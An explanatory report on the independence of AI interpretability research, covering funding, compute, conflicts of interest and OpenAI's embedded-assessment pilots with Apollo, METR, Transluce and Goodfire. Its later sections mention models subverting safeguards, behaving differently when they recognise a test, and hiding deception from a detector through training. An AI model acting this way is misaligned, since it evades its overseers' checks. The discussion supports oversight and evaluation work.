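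Transferable skills also make researchers more independent. Someone who can get a well-paid job at many other companies risks less by contradicting a manager than someone whose knowledge is useful to only one employer. But those jobs often come with equity too. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reports that two researchers left Anthropic to found Mirendil, which was soon negotiating funding at a $1 billion valuation. The founders gained more freedom to choose their research, but they still have to answer to investors.

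### What happens to the universities they leave

In the best-known study of faculty departures, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (*Journal of Finance*, 2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin tracked AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018 and examined start-ups founded by the universities' graduates. In an update of their data for Stanford University's AI Index, Carnegie Mellon had lost the most professors by 2019, at 16.

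After professors left, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at leading universities and specialists in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. Gofman and Jin found it unlikely that a local problem, such as a weak city economy, had caused both the departures and the fall in start-ups. They favor the explanation that students learned less about AI after their best teachers left.

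The result is good evidence that departures can harm students, but start-ups are an odd measure of harm to interpretability. A university could produce fewer founders and more independent critics, which would benefit the public. A fall in the number of doctoral students who learn to examine models without working for a company would be a more relevant loss, but Gofman and Jin did not measure that.

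In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found that companies were especially likely to attract deep learning specialists and researchers whose work already had a large impact. Researchers' citations rose after they moved to industry, but the gain faded with time.

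*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a more recent paper by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, links American earnings records to scientists' publications. It finds that the pay gap between industry and universities is widening at the top of the field, and that scientists who move to industry tend to publish less and patent more. Demand has since grown further. Anthropic expanded from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, although most of the new staff were probably not researchers.

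None of these studies reports separate results for interpretability. The field is so small that if five professors left, the loss could matter a great deal without showing up in statistics for AI as a whole.

### Researchers' own reasons for joining

Some researchers would probably join a frontier developer even for an academic's salary. Company researchers can look inside their employer's private models, and they have colleagues who know how those models were built and enough computing power to study large ones. Their findings can also change the products, as Google's misuse probes did. An academic who made the same discovery would have to persuade a company to act on it.

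When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this kind of research. He had co-led a safety team whose work included interpretability, and he complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His explanation for joining is easy to believe, since he then went to Anthropic, a competitor, to work on the same problem. But his experience also shows that a company can take away the access that attracted a researcher.

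These reasons are good for science, but they also create dependence. A researcher who leaves can keep any vested shares but immediately loses access to the models. For someone who cares more about the research than the money, losing access could be the stronger reason to avoid a serious quarrel with an employer.

### People who hope to be hired later

A doctoral student with no industry funding may still want a job at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Goodfire. That hope can affect which methods they learn, whose work they praise and how bluntly they report critical results. A hypothetical postdoc earning $62,232 might get a company job paying $315,000. If publishing a harsh criticism lowered the chance of an offer by five percentage points, it would cost the postdoc about $12,600 in expected salary for each year in the job, before counting equity.

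The companies may not punish criticism. Joshua Engels co-led the MIT study that found little practical advantage in sparse autoencoders, and later joined Google DeepMind, where he worked on the probes for Gemini. A careful negative result is a good way for a young researcher to show skill. His case is an easy test of the company's tolerance, however, because Google DeepMind was itself losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. A researcher who argued in a paper that Gemini was unsafe to sell would be a harder test.

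A false belief that companies won't hire their critics can discourage a student from criticising them as effectively as a true one. Disclosure rules cover past and present ties but not hopes of future employment, so a student can truthfully declare no competing interests in a paper about Claude and apply to Anthropic the following month.

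## What can universities and non-profits do with fewer resources?

Researchers at universities and non-profits depend less on AI companies' money, but they have less computing power and no routine access to the internals of the leading closed models. A grant can pay for more computing power, but access requires the company's permission. For example, only Anthropic can let an outsider study Claude's activations.

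### What a university group can afford to run

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, for days at a time. Only 15% had a budget for renting computing power online. The sample was small and came partly from social media, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on these figures in November 2026.

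Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models and also found a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Only about one paper in six gave a GPU count. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports that the share of language-processing papers using one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025.

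GPU counts understate the gap in computing power between universities and companies, since some GPUs are several times faster than others. Hao and colleagues found that universities and companies used similar numbers of GPUs in their papers, but most of the papers with the highest total computing speed came from companies.

Interpretability research is cheaper than building models because researchers can download a finished model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory was enough to run Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 together with a sparse autoencoder of 131,000 features. Such a GPU cost $4,800 in 2024, according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

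Making an SAE costs more than using one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe how Google DeepMind trained more than 2,000 SAEs on its Gemma 2 models and released them to the public. Their figures allow a rough estimate for a single SAE of that size. It learned from 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, and each batch took 0.045 seconds on eight of Google's older chips:

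8,000,000,000 / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 24 hours.

Four A100s, a type of GPU common in universities, have slightly more computing power than those eight chips. They would need up to three more days to run Gemma on the text and collect its activations. Storage is harder to find. Each layer of Gemma 2 9B produces 3,584 numbers per token, and Google DeepMind used four bytes for each number:

8,000,000,000 × 3,584 × 4 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

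A group without enough disk space to store activations can collect them while it trains the SAE, but it must run Gemma again each time it trains a new one.

The complete Gemma Scope suite took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 22,500 terabytes of storage. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110,000 terabytes of storage for the next suite. The table compares these projects with the resources of a group that has four A100 GPUs, assuming that the GPUs run at half their maximum speed where no measured time is available.

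| Experiment | What it requires | Feasible with four A100s? |
|---|---|---|
| Study Gemma 2 9B with a released SAE | One 48-gigabyte GPU | Yes |
| Train one SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 9B | A few days, and either 115 terabytes or repeated runs of Gemma | Yes, with effort |
| Train a one-billion-parameter model from scratch | 18 days | Yes |
| Train a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch | 170 days | Rarely |
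| Run Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024 | About 810 gigabytes of GPU memory | No, but a shared facility can |
| Train the first Gemma Scope suite | More than three years and 22,500 terabytes | No |
| Record Claude's activations | Anthropic's permission | No |

### How to experiment on a model that is too big to run

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compared the models that interpretability researchers study with the most capable models available. Most of the studied models were far behind the best open-weight models, and even further behind the best closed ones. More computing power and better software could close the gap with the best open-weight models, but not the remaining gap between those and the best closed models.

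The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau leads at Northeastern University, lets researchers share copies of large open-weight models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports it with a $9 million grant, which Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) announced that May. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free programming library. Suppose a researcher wants to amplify a pattern in layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B and see how the answer changes:

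1. The researcher writes a short program on a laptop, giving the prompt, the change to make at layer 40 and the results to keep.
2. NNsight does not run the program immediately. It turns the instructions into a graph, a list of operations that shows which depends on which.
3. The laptop sends this graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory.
4. NDIF runs the prompt through the model, pauses at layer 40 to make the change, and then lets the model finish.
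5. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher asked to keep.

The saving is large because researchers don't have to download the model. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its activations at one layer for a 100-token prompt take up about 1.6 megabytes. Many people can also use the same copy at once, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the system to keep users' experiments separate. A researcher can test a program on a small model on their own computer, then run almost the same code on a large one.

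NDIF is now open and free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits its public computers to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B would fill most of the largest machine's memory, so it could not run there alongside DeepSeek R1, another very large model on NDIF's list. NDIF counts more than 110 papers that used its service or NNsight, but some may have used only NNsight.

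*NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way for outsiders to probe a model without holding its parameters. A developer could offer the same kind of access to a closed model. Anthropic, for example, could run approved experiments on its own servers and return the results.

Companies have a reasonable security objection to offering a service that returns a model's internal activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered a whole layer of parameters from two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the ordinary paid service. Access to activations would reveal more. A developer could limit the data it returns and vet the users, but it would then be choosing who can check its work.

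### Do company releases make outsiders dependent again?

Interpretability researchers outside AI companies rely largely on models that companies give away. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. It used transcoders from Google DeepMind and others that the researchers trained themselves. Transcoders are small networks, similar to SAEs, that learn to imitate one component of a model by predicting its output from its input.

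This dependence did not stop them from criticizing the tools Google supplied. They argue that many transcoder features are effectively individual neurons. The Stanford and MIT tests in which SAEs performed poorly also used Google's releases. Google cannot veto such papers, and researchers keep their copy of any model they have downloaded. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses publicly released models, SAEs and labels to audit the tools that people use in practice.

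The influence is stronger over what people study. Google DeepMind decides which models and layers its suites cover, and a free suite makes SAEs and transcoders easier to study than methods that have no such suite. Holman and Bruner's industrial selection could therefore operate without payments to researchers. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* offers the suite to others even though the Google DeepMind team no longer prioritizes fundamental SAE research itself. Outsiders may therefore keep using a method partly because Google made it convenient.

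Free websites extend this influence. Neuronpedia, an open-source site, lets people use a browser to search for features, see the texts that activate them and steer a model. It hosts demonstrations of both Gemma Scope suites. A student with no GPU can start using it in minutes, but most of the models and methods there are ones that somebody has already paid for.

Fully open models reduce researchers' dependence on a model's owner, because outsiders can inspect the training data as well as the parameters. The non-profit EleutherAI released the Pythia family in 2023, with models of up to 12 billion parameters and 154 saved stages of each model's training. Researchers can use these stages to find out when a mechanism first appears, which they cannot learn from the finished model alone. But EleutherAI trained Pythia on computers provided by Stability AI, a company that sells image generators,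 so the project still depended on a company for computing power.

### Causal tracing, a university method

Some of the best-known work from outside AI companies needed only modest equipment. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov, based at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion, studied where language models store facts. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters.

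Their method, causal tracing, runs the same sentence three times. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researchers record all the activations and the probability of "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and the probability falls. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one activation from the clean run back in its original place. The effect of that activation is

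P(Seattle | restored) − P(Seattle | corrupted).

If the probability is 5% in the corrupted run and 40% in the restored run, the activation has an effect of 35 percentage points. Repeating this at every word and layer maps where the information about Seattle passes through the model.

Across 1,000 facts, noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle-layer activation at the subject's last word fragment recovered 8.7 of those points. The effect seemed to come mainly from the layer's feed-forward component, which processes each word separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that these components work like a memory that returns facts about a subject, such as "Space Needle", when given its name.

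They tested this by editing the memory. They treated one table of the component's parameters, W, as a device that turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value Wk, which represents what the model knows about it. To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Rome, they calculated a new value v and replaced W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k.

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the subject now retrieves the new fact. The matrix C summarises the keys of many other subjects, and dividing by it in this way keeps the change to their values small. The edits usually still worked when the question was reworded, and they left most similar facts unchanged. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored.

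About eleven months after the original paper, Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun tested the connection between its tracing and its editing. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), they reported almost no such relationship. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result for that fact did.

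The tracing measurements were correct. Restoring an activation brings back the answer, so that activation carries information the model can use. But information about a fact passes through many layers, and a strong enough signal inserted at any of several points may override it. Successfully editing a fact at one point was therefore weak evidence that the fact had been stored there.

This method came from universities, and most of the people who corrected it worked at Google or had done the research there. Both groups could run the experiments because the models were open. With sparse autoencoders, by contrast, companies had promoted the method and universities did much of the checking.

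### What other outside groups have added

Universities have since moved to larger models. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash and colleagues, several of them in Bau's group, studied how Llama 3 70B follows short stories in which two characters fill containers without always seeing what the other does. The model marks each character, object and content with a kind of serial number, then looks up the matching number when asked what a character believes. No customer had an obvious need for this result, but it bears on safety because a model that deceives people has to keep track of what they believe.

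Northeastern University also describes Arbor, an open project led by Bau that uses NDIF's tools to study models that reason in writing before they answer. Open collaboration can partly make up for small teams, but it also lets company researchers see an idea early and test it on more computers.

Non-profits have contributed tools as well as findings. In 2024 Transluce released automatically written descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with an interface called Monitor for exploring them. In one demonstration, the model said that 9.11 was larger than 9.8. Monitor showed activity in neurons for Bible verses and for the September 11 attacks, contexts in which 9:11 or 9/11 comes after 9:8 or 9/8. When the researchers switched off the Bible neurons, the model answered correctly. One demonstration does not show how often such repairs work, but outsiders could repeat the test because the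 model is open.

EleutherAI's researchers reported in 2025 that people could interpret transcoder features more easily than SAE features. They also proposed the skip transcoder, which adds a direct path from input to output. Google DeepMind included skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 and recommends them for tracing how a model reaches its answers. So a small non-profit improved a tool that only a rich company could build at full scale, and Google released the result publicly.

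### Conflicts of interest outside companies

Allen and Taufer, who are professors themselves, point out that when promotion depends on winning grants, professors may reasonably study what can get funded instead of what they consider most important. An academic may therefore follow a funding agency's priorities much as a company researcher follows customers' needs.

Academics also leave experiments out of their papers. Hao and colleagues compared the number of GPUs stated in 140 papers with the number the authors, most of them academics, said they had used. The authors had used more GPUs than stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Survey responses suggested that some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments missing from the final paper. This does not prove that the missing results were unfavourable, but readers of university papers cannot assume they have seen every attempt.

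Researchers can become attached to a method even without an outside funder. Meng and colleagues had invented both the tracing method and the editing method, so a successful edit made the whole project look stronger. They may have judged the evidence as a disinterested group would have, but another group, with no stake in the original interpretation, made the layer-by-layer comparison between tracing and editing.

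Universities also receive company money. Among the papers for which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, about 85% acknowledged government money, 29% company money and 10% foundation money. Some papers named more than one type. But only about 15% of all the papers gave any funding information, so the real shares could be quite different.

Companies can give outside researchers cash, free use of their models or computing credits. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt announced $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling very capable AI, including interpretability. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million. Schmidt had already invested in Anthropic and later invested in Goodfire. A one-year grant is a weaker tie than a salary, but researchers who need it to keep two students in their laboratory may worry about renewal. Credits for a company's own service also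 steer researchers towards studying that company's models from the outside, since the credits don't include access to activations.

Philanthropic funders can have personal ties to companies too. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. When the grant-maker announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and advised the grant-maker. In February 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical AI safety research, including work on model internals. A non-profit that hopes for such a grant might hesitate to criticize Anthropic, though there is no public evidence that the grant-maker's staff would punish it for doing so.

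Non-profits could have the opposite bias, toward alarming results. Donors who believe AI may cause a catastrophe are more likely to fund groups that look for signs of danger, and a group that finds none has a harder time explaining why it needs more money. An alarming result from a non-profit therefore deserves the same scrutiny as a reassuring result from a developer.

Non-profits that depend on a few donors are fragile, as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed in November 2022. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, and its founder's charitable fund had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety. The fund's staff resigned within days and warned that the fund might not honour many of its commitments. Its grantees had an indirect tie to Anthropic until the money ran out, and then had to find another source.

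### The state of public funding

Public agencies could support researchers who are independent of AI companies, but American grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 financial year while the number of new grants fell by about 20%. The success rate for proposals dropped from 26% to 19%, so researchers had to write an average of 5.3 proposals per grant, up from 3.8. This was partly because NSF began paying for more multi-year grants upfront, which left less money for new ones.

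The White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress cut it by only a few per cent. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability and the control of AI systems, led by the military research agency DARPA, but the plan itself provided no money for it.

The largest shared programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and software. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, and lists NDIF among its projects. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run NAIRR permanently. The universities with the most research supplied about 71% of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer, so more shared computers will not automatically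 reach smaller institutions.

Even these programmes include company money. NAIRR has 28 private-sector contributors, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among its original partners. In August 2025 NSF promised $75 million and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million to the non-profit Ai2 for fully open models. Nvidia has since invested in Anthropic, but it sells GPUs to nearly everyone and has little obvious reason to want a particular interpretability result. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the partners in a £15 million fund that Britain's AI Security Institute launched for alignment research, including interpretability.

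None of these figures shows how much public money goes to interpretability specifically. The clearest example of dedicated funding is NDIF's $9 million, which is less than a twentieth of what Goodfire has raised.

### How the three kinds of group compare

| | Companies | Universities | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Frontier developers can study their own closed models; specialists depend on open models or customers' permission | Mainly open models | Mainly open models; a few groups negotiate access to closed ones |
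| Speed | Fast, with engineers and computers already in place | Slower, because of grant applications, teaching and waits for GPUs | Fast in small teams that have funding |
| Freedom to publish | The employer can delay or stop a paper | High, unless a funding or access contract adds conditions | High, under similar contractual limits |
| Stability | Depends on revenue and the managers' strategy | Secure for tenured professors, but students leave and grants end | Often depends on a few donors |
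| Ability to act on findings | Can change or delay the product | Must persuade the developer or a government | Must usually do the same |

Tenure protects professors more than the doctoral students and research fellows who run most of their experiments. A student cannot wait five years to see whether an unpopular result holds up, and a fellow's post may be temporary. Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* reports, for example, that Thomas Fel studied vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute for two years before leaving for Goodfire. Universities can continue a line of research for decades, but the team often changes every few years.

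Companies' speed also varies more than the table shows. A team at a frontier developer can test an idea on a private model within days if managers support it, but can lose its computers just as quickly if the managers change their minds. A university group with four GPUs will take longer to start, but it usually doesn't need anyone outside the group to approve its research question.

Outsiders are least able to act on a finding about a closed model. If an academic built a better probe for an open model and published the code, anyone running that model could adopt it the same day. The developer of a closed model might never say whether it had tried the probe.

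## Can a company that sells interpretability tools assess an AI developer independently?

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company for a period and study models that it keeps private. This arrangement is known as an embedded assessment. METR and Transluce are non-profits. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models secretly work against their developers. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose main business is selling interpretability tools.

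Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss the risks of a company's own use of a model before release, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same, with "employee-like access".

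### What the four organisations agreed to do

The terms below come mainly from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, along with passages from the parties' statements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
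| Task | Test whether models try to subvert their safeguards | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs, and improve alignment |
| Length | Four months, with six people | Covers one training run; a second study is under discussion | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | A continuing collaboration |
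| Access | Selected models, saved stages of training, data and approved staff | Samples of the run's saved stages, outputs and monitoring records | Selected models, test results, safety documents and researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Publication | Two reports, subject to redaction | Findings, subject to redaction | Findings, but not about models used only inside OpenAI | Some findings as the work progresses |
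| Main audience | The public and OpenAI | The public and OpenAI | The public and OpenAI | OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most precisely defined task, which is to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo can query intermediate versions of models and see the available reasoning and rewards from their training. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

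METR may set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

### Who controls what they publish?

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is embarrassing, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A reader could therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without seeing the evidence.

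The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that the company switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified claims, but it also lets the company keep a true account out of a report when an employee's word is the only evidence.

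These terms are still better than some earlier ones, because Apollo's right to describe its restrictions lets readers judge how much they may be missing. In June 2026 METR disclosed that OpenAI had required it to submit a post for review and approval before publication. METR had attached a similar note to its August 2025 report on GPT-5, adding that no other report on its website had needed such approval. A company with a right of approval can block a text or bargain over its wording, and readers may not know what changed.

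METR's notes show why a non-profit is not automatically independent. METR has long said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removed one source of pressure, but METR still needed OpenAI's permission to publish what it had learned from confidential information.

### Goodfire's position

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI and use its commercial platform to analyse the inside of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI calling its own researchers the "primary audience" for the results. They will use the findings to make their models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

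This gives Goodfire two conflicts of interest. It has a commercial reason to please OpenAI, which could become a larger customer or recommend Goodfire to others. It also has a reason not to admit publicly that its platform missed a serious fault. A university group using free software would have the second conflict only if it had invented the method.

The first conflict extends beyond OpenAI. Suppose, using invented figures, that Goodfire hopes to sell to five developers for $20 million a year each, and that publishing an embarrassing finding about one of them would reduce its chance of winning each contract by 10 percentage points. Publishing would then cost Goodfire $10 million a year in expected revenue. But it could also increase revenue from other customers, because banks and hospitals that buy Goodfire's tools might trust it more after it criticised a powerful client.

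Anthropic owns a stake in Goodfire and could benefit from a damaging report about OpenAI, but the stake is too small for this to matter much. Confidentiality is probably a bigger concern, since Goodfire's researchers will see the internals of OpenAI's unreleased models while a direct competitor owns shares in their employer. Owning a few shares does not entitle Anthropic to see that information, and OpenAI evidently considered the risk acceptable. Several of Goodfire's venture investors also have a stake in Anthropic.

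The other assessors have products too. Apollo advertises a tool called Watcher on its website, and Transluce offers Docent, which helps people analyse the behaviour of AI agents. But Apollo and Transluce have described questions about OpenAI that their reports should answer, while OpenAI expects Goodfire's platform to help its engineers build a better model.

### OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire

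OpenAI and Goodfire have both announced the collaboration, its purpose and Goodfire's use of its platform. Goodfire has also confirmed Anthropic's investment and its own February valuation. The account of a possible purchase is based on The Information's report about the two companies' talks over the summer.

ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, attributes the details to unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. No purchase followed. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

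The report is plausible, and The Information has good sources in the industry, but neither company has confirmed the price as a formal offer. If the report is accurate, it is evidence both for and against Goodfire's independence. Managers who only wanted a quick profit would probably have accepted four times their last valuation. But their reported plan depends on selling to the companies that Goodfire might assess, and OpenAI could make another offer. A potential buyer also has some influence without making a new offer, because Goodfire's staff may remember that OpenAI once valued Goodfire at $5 billion.

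### Assessor or contractor?

Most of what Goodfire has agreed to do is better described as contract work for OpenAI than as assessment, because OpenAI's researchers will receive the findings first and decide how to use them. An assessor gives a judgment that other people can rely on when they decide whether to trust a company. Mowshowitz, who is happy that OpenAI is getting help with interpretability, also thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

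OpenAI advises that a useful evaluation report should specify the claim the evaluation is meant to test. Apollo's four claims meet this standard. "Improve alignment" is an engineering goal, and a report on it could describe many successes without showing whether the model was safe.

Contractors can still do more for safety than assessors. If Goodfire notices during training that a model is learning to hide its mistakes, OpenAI can change the training that week. Apollo might report the same problem more independently, but several months later. Goodfire calls this work "model forensics" and hopes to find problems that ordinary monitoring misses. Few outside groups have the skills to do it, and OpenAI would have gained little by excluding Goodfire for having customers.

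The problem would be harder if Goodfire both helped train a model and assessed it. Suppose its researchers found a pattern associated with deception, helped OpenAI train the model to suppress it, and used the same platform to conclude that the deception had disappeared. They would be assessing their own work with the same tool. As the dispute over intentional design showed, training against a detector can hide a problem from that detector without removing it. A separate group would need to test the model with different methods.

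### Critics say the access falls short of Altman's promise

Most of the criticism applied to all four agreements. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the assessors seemed really able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio). None could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who contacts them and is not on Apollo's list of approved employees.

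Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research teams, and that it has set different terms for each organisation. The magazine argued that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones has a conflict of interest too, since it disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the limits in the published terms exist regardless. Different terms can be reasonable, since someone reviewing a set of tests needs different records from someone studying a training run.

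Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of organisations and the value of the projects, but said that their access fell far short of an employee's. He pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

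In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its main safety claims.

OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed standard, but it had proposals to choose from. Two months earlier, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the policy institute GovAI and elsewhere, had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommended that assessors examine the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. The November projects cover alignment and some monitoring, but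 most are temporary. In September, Apollo had called for access equivalent to an employee's, so it compromised by accepting less in November.

The pilots also improve on what came before. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, and six days in total. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Six people working for four months should be able to check far more themselves.

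### An experiment with independent auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could lose clients.

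The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four main features:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers measured a random sample of the same chimneys and waste pipes again, which let the researchers check the auditors' figures.
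4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

The remaining plants kept the old system. The researchers also sent engineers to those plants, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common form of air pollution. Independent measurements found that 59% did, so auditors had wrongly reported at least 52 of every 100 plants as within the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the legal maximum, which is hard to explain by careless measurement alone.

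Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual variation between plants. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

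The main limitation is that the researchers introduced several changes together. The experiment is strong evidence that the combination worked, but not that random assignment would have been enough without the second measurements or the better pay.

### US rules for financial auditors

American companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, so US law tries to protect auditors' independence in other ways. Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the company and another $27 million for other services. It could have lost both sources of income if it had reported damaging problems in Enron's accounts.

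The act bars a firm that audits a listed company from also doing certain other work for it, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and internal auditing. The firm may provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, are based partly on the principles that auditors should not check their own work or act as managers for their clients. An audit firm also loses its independence if a client owns shares in it or has agreed to buy them.

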